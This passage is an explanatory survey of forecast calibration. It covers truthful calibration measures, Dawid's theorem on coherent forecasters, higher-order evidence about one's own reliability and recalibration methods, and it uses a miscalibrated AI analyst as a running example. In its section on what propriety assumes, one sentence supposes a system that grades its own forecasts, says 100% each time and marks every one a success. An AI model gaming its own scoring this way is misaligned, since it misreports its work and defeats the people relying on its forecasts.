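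Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that is complete (it becomes negligible for accurate forecasts as the record grows), sound (it stays substantial for systematically wrong ones) and truthful (it gives the forecaster no reason to misreport). Expected calibration error (ECE) is complete and sound but not truthful. Proper scoring rules are sound and truthful but not complete, since someone who correctly says 50% about a fair coin has a Brier score of 0.25 however often she tosses it. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that under smooth calibration error, a widely studied measure, strategic forecasting does far better than honesty on any long series of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the incentive to misreport isn't limited to contrived sequences.

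Smooth calibration error is the largest weighted sum of forecasting errors possible when the weights can change only gradually with the forecast. To discourage gaming, Haghtalab and colleagues average this measure over all possible subsets of the forecasts. In some subsets, a deliberate error counts but the earlier error it was meant to cancel does not. Under the averaged measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. This removes the very large rewards for gaming, although some advantage may remain.

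### Hedging against regret

Some calibration measures are designed to protect people who act on forecasts. U-calibration measures the most that any user would have gained by acting on one fixed probability throughout instead of following the forecasts. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that this measure rewards exaggerated uncertainty.

In their example, half of the events have a 20% chance of happening and half have an 80% chance. Suppose there are 500 of each, and by luck 22% of the first group happen. A user who acts only when the forecast exceeds 21% would follow the honest forecast of 20% and do nothing, but she would have done better by acting every time. Honest forecasts typically leave some user in this position. Forecasts of 40% and 60% almost never do, because ordinary luck won't push the frequency in the first group above 40%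 or the frequency in the second below 60%.

The false forecasts harm some users. Someone with a 30% threshold for acting now acts on events that have only a 20% chance. U-calibration misses this harm because it compares her only with people who rely on one fixed probability. Since half of all the events happen, the best-performing of those people would also have acted every time.

Qiao and Zhao's alternative, step calibration, adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below a cut-off and takes the largest total, positive or negative, over all cut-offs. The hedger's 40% forecasts add up to 200 expected events, but about 100 will happen, so her error is about 100, while an honest forecaster's would usually be around ten. When events are independent, this measure is also truthful up to a constant factor if it is computed on random subsets. Qiao and Zhao prove that no complete measure can protect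 all users and be truthful on every sequence. Their counterexample depends on true probabilities that respond to past outcomes with unlimited precision, and adding a little random noise to those probabilities removes most of the conflict.

### A perfectly truthful measure

Hartline and colleagues found a measure that, under stricter assumptions, entirely removes the incentive to misreport. Their averaged two-bin calibration error splits the forecasts at a cut-off between 0 and 1 into those below it and those at or above it. In each bin, it subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all cut-offs.

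The proof relies on the fact that the variance of a sum of independent events is the sum of their variances. Each bin's expected squared error is therefore the squared bias of its forecasts plus the variances of its events. Honest forecasts have no bias, and the variances add up to the same total however the forecaster divides the events between the bins, so she can't gain by moving forecasts around. Binned calibration scores lose this property when they divide each bin's squared error by the number of cases in it, which rewards putting everything into one bin.

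The measure is also complete and sound, and a small change in the forecasts changes it only slightly. For the 80% and 20% claims, honest forecasts and a constant 50% both have an expected error of 0.08, so the analyst gains nothing by either revealing or hiding what it knows. Honesty becomes strictly better if the claims are a random sample. If each of the two claims is equally likely to be an 80% or a 20% claim, the constant forecast's expected error rises to 0.125, while that of the honest forecasts stays at 0.08.

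These guarantees require that the outcomes be independent and that the forecaster make every forecast before learning any outcome. Independence matters even with only two claims. If the claims must be both true or both false, with a 50% chance of each, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.25. Forecasting 40% for one and 60% for the other reduces it to 0.226, because some cut-offs then put the claims in different bins.

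Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster learns outcomes along the way, even if the events are independent. Suppose a forecaster honestly gives each of a series of fair coin tosses a 50% chance of heads, and every toss lands tails. If equally many events that are certain to happen come next, the forecaster can make the record look perfect by giving those 50% too, because half of all the 50% forecasts will then have come true. A calibration measure will tend to score this record better than an honest one. Such histories are extremely rare, however, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures with a small Brier score component for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows.

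Forecasters can also exploit calibration errors on questions with several possible answers. Researchers often measure calibration only for a model's top answer, but *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a forecaster can lower this error by changing which answer comes top. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers prevents this. The paper also compares versions of an image classifier. Changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 could reverse their ranking under a standard calibration error, while the paper's truthful measures kept broadly the same order.

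The Brier score and the logarithmic rule are better than a truthful calibration measure for paying or training a forecaster, because they reward forecasts for being informative as well as honest. A truthful calibration measure is more useful for checking whether events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply.

### What propriety assumes

All these proofs assume that someone records the outcome correctly. Suppose a clerk mistakenly marks one in ten failed forecasts as successes. A forecaster who believes 70% gets her best expected Brier score by saying 73%, the probability that the clerk will record a success. A system that grades its own forecasts could say 100% each time, mark every forecast as a success and receive a perfect score.

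The proofs also assume that the report doesn't change the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this condition in his 1956 work on scoring rules. The assumption is reasonable for rain but not for every forecast about people. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of public predictions about the stock market. Similarly, if an analyst publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, and this frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, the forecast may score well because it helped cause the failure.

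## Can a coherent forecaster learn that it is miscalibrated?

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making her next forecast is certain, before she starts, that she will be calibrated in the long run. So even if her "90%" claims come true only 75% of the time, she can't accept that she is overconfident. Dawid took this result as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard for a rational forecaster. Seidenfeld's objection to long-run calibration rests on the same result.

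### The theorem

Dawid's forecaster is a Bayesian. She starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible course of the weather, and changes her forecasts only to take account of what she has since observed. Each day, her forecast for tomorrow is the probability of rain given everything that has happened so far, including how her earlier forecasts turned out.

A critic then picks some test days and compares the forecaster's average forecast on those days with the share of them that were wet. The critic can use any selection rule that relies only on information available the day before, such as "every Sunday", "every day with a forecast near 30%" or "every day after a wet day". The rule "every day that stayed dry" isn't allowed, because it would make almost any forecaster look bad. If a permitted rule keeps selecting days forever, the forecaster believes with probability one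 that the gap between the two figures will shrink to zero.

This is because she expects every error to be zero on average. If she forecasts 30%, she thinks there is a 0.3 chance of being 0.7 too low and a 0.7 chance of being 0.3 too high, and these cancel out. This is true every day, whatever happened before, so in her view past errors don't help predict the direction of the next one. As with independent forecasts, the standard error of her average error is at most 5 percentage points after 100 test days and half a point after 10,000.

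A coherent forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated is based on her own probabilities, so it can be mistaken. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even one. She is coherent, so she is also certain of being calibrated, but her forecasts will probably turn out wrong within days. Dawid (1985) showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two series of forecasts that pass a strict version of the calibration test must agree in the long run. If two forecasters with the same information go on disagreeing, at least one must therefore fail the test, even though each, if coherent, was certain at the start that she would pass.

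### Eighty surprises in a hundred days

Dawid's example of the problem uses medians. Every day the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's high in Denver is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Suppose that over 100 days the high exceeds her median 80 times. Each day she gave this a 50% chance, whatever had happened before, so by her own probabilities the 100 days were like 100 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 80 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 6 in 10 billion.

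An outsider who began with only a one-in-a-million suspicion that the medians would be too low four times out of five, and otherwise trusted them, would now be more than 99% sure of it. The forecaster can't begin with that suspicion, because if she thought there was an 80% chance that tomorrow's high would exceed the number she was about to state, that number wouldn't be her median. So whatever median she states on day 101, she has to give it a 50% chance of being too low and attribute the last 100 days to bad luck.

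A coherent forecaster can still learn about the weather. Dawid describes one who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, and who starts out thinking all values of that chance are equally likely. After *r* wet days out of *n*, her forecast is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). She starts at 50%, and if 80 of the first 100 days are wet, she reaches 81/102, or about 79%. The record has changed her forecast without any recalibration, and she can't coherently correct the 79% again using the same record.

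### Recalibrating after the fact

This also makes the AI analyst's conversion table suspect, at least when the analyst applies it to itself. The usual argument for turning 90% into 75% is that all claims at one level of confidence are interchangeable. Dawid objects that the analyst would then give two probabilities to the same event. An analyst that gets feedback as it goes can't reply that the 90% came before it looked at its record and the 75% came after, because it already had the record when it said 90%.

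A coherent forecaster can learn that it is miscalibrated if it makes all its forecasts at once. Suppose a quiz-taker thinks a quiz is equally likely to be hard, with a 60% chance of getting each answer right, or easy, with an 80% chance. She therefore gives each of her 100 answers a 70% chance of being right. She then learns that 30 of her first 50 answers were right. This result is about 187 times as likely on a hard quiz as on an easy one, so she should lower her confidence in the other 50 answers to about 60%. The change is coherent because she didn't know those results when she made her original forecasts.

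The quiz-taker never expected to be calibrated. She thought that either about 60% or about 80% of her answers would be right, and 70% was a compromise between the two. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback, a coherent person expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events if and only if she regards them as independent. The quiz-taker doesn't regard her answers as independent, because each wrong answer makes it more likely that the quiz is hard.

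A language model that answers 1,000 questions in one batch can therefore recalibrate coherently when it learns the results. A client can also use the conversion table coherently, even if the analyst had constant feedback, because the client doesn't have to share the analyst's probabilities. When the analyst gives an event a 90% chance, the client can give it 75%.

### What each way out gives up

The forecaster could try to avoid the problem by starting with a prior broad enough to include the truth. If the weather follows one of the models she is considering, and she can tell these models apart from her observations, her forecasts will approach the true probabilities under fairly mild conditions. She will then be calibrated in fact as well as in her own opinion. But this assumes that her prior includes the right model, and a bad record is often a reason to doubt that.

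Suppose each day's weather, wet or dry, matches the previous day's 80% of the time, so half of all days are wet. A forecaster who assumes a constant chance of rain will settle on about 50%, and her calibration curve will look excellent. But it rains on 80% of days that follow a wet day. She gave this pattern probability zero, so no amount of data will lead her to it. She can add models in which the weather depends on the previous day's, but she could still miss a longer pattern for the same reason.

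Even a forecaster whose prior includes the truth may fail to learn it. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) recounts results by the statistician David Freedman about learning the chances of repeated, independent events. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, a forecaster whose prior excludes no region of possibilities is practically guaranteed to learn the true chances. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a forecaster with such a prior can become ever more confident in a false hypothesis.

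Dawid prefers to treat a forecaster's probabilities like statistical software. A hospital that uses a program for diagnosis will modify or replace it once its predictions clearly conflict with the outcomes. This isn't paradoxical, because nobody thought the program was infallible. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) develops this into a general view, inspired by Karl Popper, which treats probability models as theories that observations can discredit. On this view, a probability of one describes somebody's belief, which may not match reality.

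This is a sensible way to manage a forecasting system, but it gives up coherence, as Dawid admits. He could find no clear logical principle for when to discard a model, and no guarantee that the replacement would be better calibrated. Kadane adds that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. A forecaster who has already decided how to respond to every possible record also seems to have no reason to respond differently when one of them occurs. The 1984 paper *The calibration question* allows a forecaster to attribute bad results to luck, provided she weighs this against the inadequacy of her own knowledge.

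But Kadane also points out that nobody could work out such a complete set of probabilities, because it would have to anticipate every future observation and every new theory of the weather. This makes the drawback of Dawid's approach smaller than it looks. A real forecaster has only a rough approximation to a coherent prior, and she can learn from a bad record that the approximation was poor.

Another option is to keep the prior but stop treating probability one as certainty. Coherence allows possible events to have probability zero, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. Dawid thinks only events we can safely ignore, like that one, should have probability zero. This is a looser form of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which gives every possible event a probability above zero. Miscalibration is too common to ignore, yet a coherent forecaster has to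 give it probability zero. If she privately doubts that she will be calibrated, her stated probabilities no longer express what she believes, and there is little reason to trust her other probabilities.

Engineers would probably leave the forecaster alone and put a separate correction procedure around it. But Kadane and Fischhoff show in *A cautionary note on global recalibration* (2013) that a single conversion table can't correct every probability and keep the results coherent. Suppose ten companies are competing for one contract, and the analyst gives each a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing. If the table turns 90% into 75%, it has to turn 10% into 25%, and the ten companies' chances of winning add up to 250%. They add up to 100% only if the table leaves 10% alone, and then it must leave 90% alone too. The same argument works for any number of equally likely possibilities,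 so the only table that always preserves coherence is one that changes nothing.

A correction that depends on the event as well as the number can avoid this. If a forecaster predicts rain too often, for example, the procedure can lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% chance of a dry day to 30%. When a single table improves all of a forecaster's numbers, Kadane and Fischhoff conclude that those numbers weren't coherent probabilities to begin with. An analyst's chances for the ten companies, for instance, are already incoherent if they add up to 130%.

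A correction procedure fixed in advance is coherent for a single rain forecast each day. If the corrected forecast depends only on the past record of wet and dry days, the forecaster and the procedure together behave exactly like one coherent forecaster with a different prior. But this combined system is just as certain of its own calibration as the original forecaster was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* propose keeping judgements about the track record at a separate, higher level. Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no prior is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes.

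### Is the certainty arrogant?

Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that failure to be calibrated is the normal case, in one mathematical sense of "normal", which makes it harder to excuse a forecaster for being certain of success. His test of calibration divides days into those with a forecast of at least 50% for snow and those with a lower one, and requires only that the average error in each group shrink to zero.

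Two players take turns extending the weather record by as many days as they like. One of them, the spoiler, makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. Every forecast on her days is wrong by at least 0.5, so if she goes on long enough, the average error in at least one group of forecasts will exceed 0.25, however good the record was before. The other player can bring the average errors back down on his turn, but she can always raise them again on hers, so they never settle to zero. This strategy works against any forecaster. In topology, such a winning strategy means that the sequences on which the forecaster succeeds form a negligible set, and that failure is "typical".

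In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot concludes that if rationality requires us to be Bayesians, it also requires us to be certain of succeeding at a task even when we know that success is rare among the possibilities. He calls this a kind of arrogance. He is criticizing the idea that Bayesianism describes how a rational person must think. He doesn't think the arrogance is a special problem for pragmatic statisticians, because calibration in this sense is remote from practical questions.

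An outcome can be topologically typical, in Belot's sense, and still be very unlikely. If you toss a fair coin forever, you are practically certain to get heads half of the time in the long run, but Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that the sequences with that property are topologically negligible. Belot's result is therefore very weak evidence that any actual forecaster will fail. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando studies the related question of whether a Bayesian's beliefs will converge to the truth, and finds that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, though not for all.

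Nielsen and Stewart read Belot as making the more modest claim that some doubt about one's own success should be permissible. That claim is hard to reject and hardly needs the topology, since one realistic way of failing is enough to make some doubt reasonable. They think Bayesians can allow this doubt by dropping countable additivity, and *Bayesian Humility* (2016) takes the same approach. Under countable additivity, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti had already rejected this rule because it rules out a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket would need probability zero, so the probabilities would sum to zero even though some ticket is certain to win.

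Dropping the rule allows a forecaster to doubt that she will be calibrated in the infinite long run, but it doesn't help the forecaster in Denver. If she learns only whether each day's high exceeded her median, a 100-day record can take only finitely many forms, so the ordinary rule for adding probabilities is enough to constrain her. She must still give 80 or more highs above her median a chance of about 6 in 10 billion, and even after seeing them, she must give her next median a 50% chance of being too low.

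## How should evidence of one's own unreliability change one's confidence?

A pilot works out that she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles past her planned airport. Then she notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where thin air can cause hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning and that people rarely notice at first. Her altitude gives her a reason to doubt her calculation, even though it has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. The sleepless doctor likewise has a reason to doubt her judgment, although her 36 hours awake don't affect whether her patient has an embolism.

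Philosophers call the fuel gauge and the lab tests first-order evidence because they bear directly on the question. The altitude and the missed sleep are higher-order evidence because they bear on how well someone has judged the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-doubt notes that higher-order evidence affects only the person it is about. Someone on the ground who did the same calculation from the same readings has no reason to doubt it, but a fuel leak would give both people reason to doubt the conclusion. The AI analyst's record, in which only 75% of its "90%" forecasts came true, is also higher-order evidence because it is about the analyst rather than the takeover it is now forecasting.

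### Why self-doubt looks incoherent

David Christensen gave the name Self-Respect to the principle that your confidence in a claim *q*, given that your confidence in *q* is *x*, should be *x*:

P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *x*

Anyone who breaks this rule disapproves of her own current opinion, as the doctor seems to do. But a coherent person who knows exactly what she believes can't break it, because she is already certain what her confidence is, so taking it as given changes nothing.

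The same problem arises if the doctor tries to state her doubt outright. Suppose she is 99% sure of the embolism and knows that she is this sure. She can't also give a 5% chance to "I am almost certain of this and it is false". She has no doubt about the first half, so she would have to give a 5% chance to there being no embolism, and she gives that only 1%.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish learning that a faculty is unreliable (it doesn't track the truth well) from learning that it is anti-reliable (it tends to be wrong). They prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject. In their view, someone with evidence that she is usually wrong should change her beliefs until the description no longer fits, and conclude only that she *was* usually wrong. The encyclopedia entry objects that this leaves her without a reason to change,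 because the doubt applies only to her past self. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people, unlike ideal ones, are sometimes more rational for believing that they are usually wrong.

The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush thinks that Self-Respect conflates two principles. In *Second Guessing*, she describes a witness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Noticing that she is 95% sure gives the witness no reason to change her mind unless she also knows about the research. Roush therefore keeps Self-Respect for people who have no information about their reliability and rejects it for everyone else.

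### Treating oneself as an instrument

People trust a thermometer only as far as they think it reliable. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, Roger White asks whether we should treat our own judgement in the same way. He discusses, without quite defending, a rule now known as guess calibration. Under this rule, your confidence in a conclusion should equal your prior expected reliability on that question. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

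1. Your confidence that an instrument's reading is right should equal its expected reliability, which is an average of how reliable it might be, weighted by how likely you think each possibility is.
2. Your reasoning is an instrument that turns evidence into conclusions.
3. You can't use a piece of reasoning to check its own reliability.
4. So your confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected before working through the evidence.

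Under the third premise, the pilot cannot argue that her answer is correct and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. Philosophers call this requirement independence.

The first premise is wrong unless the reliability figure accounts for how likely each answer was beforehand. Suppose the tired doctor is right 60% of the time, whether or not a patient has an embolism, and only 10% of such patients have one. When she diagnoses an embolism, her chance of being right is (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 14%, not 60%. For the same reason, an instrument that does no better than chance should not change your confidence. Miriam Schoenfield points out in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* that someone who was 80% sure of a claim before consulting such an instrument should go back to 80%, not to 50%.

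### Anton and Ana

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, test guess calibration on a case where the two answers can start out equally likely. Anton, an anaesthetist, must choose between dose A and dose B. His evidence strongly supports B, and he concludes that B is right. His colleague Ana misreads the same evidence and concludes that A is right. The hospital's chef then confesses to both that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in their food, and says that doctors in this state choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were harmless, but neither doctor has reason to suspect that.

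Under guess calibration, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Ana should be 60% confident in A, and both would be fully rational. Sliwa and Horowitz object that Ana misjudged the evidence, and that lowering her confidence doesn't correct that mistake. They also imagine someone who has no reason to doubt herself and whose evidence makes a claim 80% likely. For the first time in her life, she makes a mistake and becomes 80% confident that the claim is false, yet she would still be rational under guess calibration.

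Sliwa and Horowitz propose a rule they call evidential calibration. When the evidence favours a conclusion, your confidence in *that* conclusion should equal the expected reliability of your best guess. Anton should still be 60% confident in B, but so should Ana, because the evidence favours B.

Evidential calibration gets the difference between the two doctors right, but Ana can't follow it. The chef told her only how often doctors in her state go wrong, so she doesn't know whether she has gone wrong or which dose should get the 60%. This is a serious drawback in a rule for self-correction, because an AI analyst that could tell which conclusion its evidence really favoured would already have drawn it. The rule works better as a standard that someone with a better view of the evidence can use to judge the analyst.

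The rule also leaves out how strong the evidence is. Anton ends up at 60% whether his evidence made B 70% likely or 99% likely. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that a long mathematical proof gives its conclusion the strongest possible support, but a mathematician with reason to doubt her reasoning should still worry about it.

Another oddity is that after following the rule, Anton should suspect that he is too confident. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the evidence favours A, and if it does, the rule requires him to be only 40% confident in B. On average, he expects the right confidence in B to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, but he is 60% confident. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this mismatch as a consequence of letting people be unsure what their evidence supports.

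### Roush's correction

Roush derives her rule from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle. Under this principle, if you think an event has a certain objective chance, and you have no inside information about how it will turn out, your confidence that it will happen should equal that chance. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should be 75% confident of heads on the next toss. Roush extends the principle from chance to other kinds of objective probability, including a person's reliability.

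Suppose the AI analyst has just given a takeover a 90% chance.

1. The analyst's confidence in the takeover is 90%.
2. According to its calibration curve, the objective probability of such a claim when the analyst is 90% confident is 75%.
3. So the objective probability of the takeover is 75%.
4. By the Principal Principle, the analyst's confidence should be 75%.

Roush calls the general rule Cal. With PR for objective probability, it reads

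P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

Under a second rule, Re-Cal, the analyst should move from *x* to *y* once it learns both facts. This gives the same result as the conversion table, but Roush gives the analyst a reason to apply the table to itself. The rule can also raise confidence if the record shows that the analyst has been underconfident.

The analyst can rarely be certain of its calibration curve. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) handles this by averaging over the possible curves, weighted by their probability. If the analyst is 60% sure that its "90%" judgments are right 75% of the time, and 40% sure that they are right 90% of the time, its new confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.81.

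Roush applies the same formula to a pilot who is 99% sure that she has enough fuel and thinks there is a 50% chance that hypoxia has made her unreliable. The pilot has no idea which way she would err, so Roush uses 50% as the average probability of enough fuel if she is unreliable. Her confidence falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 74.5%. If she had started at 70%, it would have fallen only to 60%. The fallback figure of 50% is questionable. If the pilot was already 80% sure before she did the calculation, Schoenfield's point about useless instruments suggests falling back to 80%, which gives 89.5%.

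Re-Cal doesn't correct Ana's mistake either, only her confidence. If 60% is the value on her curve, she ends up 60% confident in A, as she did under guess calibration. But Re-Cal uses how sure she was as well as what she concluded, so a stronger forecast can stay stronger after the correction, as the analyst's forecasts do. Ana can also follow the rule with the information she has.

Disagreement with another judge is also higher-order evidence. In *Second Guessing*, two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $45 while the other gets $43. Each thinks that both of them are reliable, but two incompatible answers can't both be more than 50% likely. Roush concludes that the friends need more information before they can say who should change their answer. Even without it, they can lower their confidence in both answers. If each is normally right 90% of the time and their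 errors are independent, exactly one of them is right in 18% of cases, and both are wrong with different answers in at most 1%. Once they disagree, each answer is therefore between 47% and 50% likely to be right.

### Does this escape Dawid's theorem?

Roush's framework allows a coherent reasoner to accept the second step of the analyst's argument, even though Dawid's coherent forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated in the long run and so may seem unable to accept it. First, Roush's reasoner isn't completely certain what her own degrees of belief are, whereas Dawid's forecaster knows her forecasts exactly. Second, Roush states reliability as an objective probability, and the laws of probability alone don't require anyone's degrees of belief to match objective probabilities. A reasoner who is 90% confident and thinks the objective probability is 75% violates the Principal Principle,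 but she is still coherent, so she can update on what she has learned.

A witness can more easily be unsure what they believe than a program that logs every number. The analyst has a record of writing "90%", so it can be uncertain only about whether that figure expresses what it believes. Such a mismatch is plausible for a language model, because its stated probability can distort a better internal signal.

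Coherence also limits how long the analyst can put off the correction. If it accepts Cal, it can say 90% only while it gives the 75% curve at most a 40% chance of being right. At 40%, its confidence in the takeover can be no higher than 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90, which assumes the takeover is certain if the curve is wrong. If it is surer of the curve than that, it should already have said less than 90%, so Re-Cal is best suited to new evidence about one's reliability.

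### Does the original evidence keep its force?

Some philosophers reject all three rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives an argument based on Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's work. The argument is clearest if the pilot's instrument readings logically entail that she has enough fuel.

1. The readings entail that there is enough fuel.
2. Learning her altitude adds to the pilot's evidence and takes nothing away, so her evidence still entails it.
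3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality still requires her to believe that there is enough fuel.

If this is right, the pilot would violate a requirement of rationality by following a rule that lowers her confidence. A defender could add an exception to the third premise for people who might be impaired. But the pilot might also have reason to doubt that she is applying the exception correctly, and it would then need its own exception. If some rule has to be immune to doubt, it is unclear why it shouldn't be the original one. Brian Weatherson and Allen Coates similarly argue that a norm still applies to someone who has evidence that she has broken it.

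On this view, the pilot should stay sure about the fuel while also thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support her belief. Philosophers call this level-splitting. Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies, among others, instead think that an ideally rational person would dismiss the doubt altogether.

Both positions lead to strange behaviour. Sliwa and Horowitz imagine Anton admitting that he has no right to be so confident in dose B, and then preparing to inject it because B is correct. A level-splitting pilot would have to think that if hypoxia caused her belief about the fuel, she was lucky to have hypoxia. And if she counted each of her conclusions as a success, she could soon build a record that seemed to prove she was reliable.

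The opponents are right that doubt makes some people less accurate. Anton was correct, so lowering his confidence in B from 99% to 60% worsens his Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.16. But suppose a large group of doctors really have eaten such mushrooms, and each is 99% sure of a dose but right only 60% of the time. Their average Brier score is 0.392 if they ignore the warning and 0.24 if they all lower their confidence to 60%. Anton himself can't tell whether he is among those who are right.

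In earlier work, Schoenfield explains the conflict by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. If you have to leave the house at 10:30 but always run late, the best plan to follow is leaving at 10:30, but the best plan to make is leaving at 10:00. "Believe what the evidence supports" would be the better plan to make for anyone who could carry it out perfectly. An analyst whose "90%" forecasts come true 75% of the time does better with a plan that corrects for this overconfidence.

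*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* traces the difficulty to the standard Bayesian assumption that an ideal reasoner has worked out what every possible set of readings would support before she boards the plane. Nothing that later happens to her brain is then relevant, but real pilots have to do this reasoning in the air. Schoenfield suggests describing such a pilot with two sets of probabilities, one for what she would say at once and one for what she would say after careful thought. In forming the first set, she treats the second as expert opinion, and she stops trusting it when she learns about the hypoxia. This describes real reasoners well, but Schoenfield doesn't offer it as a theory of ideal ones.

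### When to stop doubting

Once the analyst has lowered its confidence from 90% to 75%, it can ask how reliable it is when it says 75%. The answer might lead to another correction, and then another. *Second Guessing* compares this to chronic self-doubt, which psychologists link with indecision, anxiety and low self-esteem.

Roush answers that each round of correction raises a new question and therefore needs new evidence. To check its corrected forecast, the analyst needs cases in which it first thought 90% and then lowered this to 75%, rather than old forecasts that started at 75%. It has no such cases when it first adopts the correction. Suppose it later collects 40 of them and 28 (70%) came true. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the analyst has hardly any reason to change the 75%. In practice, Roush expects people to run out of evidence very early, perhaps after the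 first correction.

This works when the doubt concerns one kind of judgement, but less well if the pilot has reason to doubt all her reasoning, including her reasoning about her own reliability. Sliwa and Horowitz call this general defeat and admit that they have no solution. They think it plausible that there is no answer to what she should believe. An outside check would help her more than another rule, because somebody on the ground can redo the calculation.

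### Which past cases count?

The analyst's figure of 75% comes from all 300 of its "90%" forecasts. If the new forecast is about a court case, perhaps only forecasts about court cases should count. Suppose there were 60 of these and 36 came true, or 60%. Suppose also that the new case is a patent case, and that five of the 60 forecasts were about patent cases and all five came true. The analyst's 90% should then become 75%, 60% or 100%, depending on which past forecasts count.

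Roush advises using the most specific class whose features you have reason to think relevant and for which you have data. The analyst should therefore use its 60% success rate on court cases rather than its overall rate of 75%, since the court-case rate is about 2.7 standard errors lower. It shouldn't use the rate for patent cases. An analyst whose true success rate was 60% would get five out of five right about 8% of the time, so these cases are weak evidence that patents are different. Roush doesn't say how much data is enough, but her averaging formula allows a compromise. If the analyst is 80% sure that the court-case figure is the right one, and otherwise trusts the overall figure, its confidence should be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 63%.

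Independence also requires Anton to describe his situation in terms that don't assume his conclusion, such as the type of test results and the state he is in. If he could compare himself only with doctors who had read this evidence correctly, he would count as perfectly reliable and the chef's warning would make no difference. Sliwa and Horowitz admit that there is no agreed way to decide which descriptions meet this requirement.

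A new analyst has no past cases. Evidential calibration treats a reasoner who knows nothing about her own reliability like one with ample evidence that she is perfectly reliable. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this because people need their faculties to prove those faculties reliable, so they could never begin if the proof had to come first. The analyst's client doesn't face this problem and can wait for enough outcomes before relying on the analyst.

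## Can correction from outcomes be guaranteed to work?

The client can use a record of settled forecasts to build a correction in several ways. A correction fitted once to that record works only if future cases resemble past ones. A correction that is updated after each outcome has guarantees that hold whatever the outcomes are, but they apply only to long-run averages.

### Correcting from a finished record

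The analyst's conversion table, which uses the observed frequency at each level, makes no assumption about the shape of the calibration curve. But it needs plenty of cases at every level, and it has no entry for 80% because the analyst has never said 80%.

Other methods fit a curve to the record. Platt scaling converts a forecast *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. It multiplies the log-odds by a number *a*, adds a number *b* and converts the result back to a probability (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023, *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*). The values of *a* and *b* are the ones that give the best logarithmic score on the record. A value of *a* between 0 and 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, while *b* corrects a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Temperature scaling leaves out *b* and divides the log-odds by a number called the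 temperature.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as stated confidence rises. If the analyst's 70% forecasts had come true 78% of the time, more often than its 90% forecasts, isotonic regression would have merged the two levels and assigned both their combined frequency of 77%. On the analyst's real record, it gives the same answer as the conversion table.

| Stated confidence | Conversion table or isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
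|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| 70% | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 50% |

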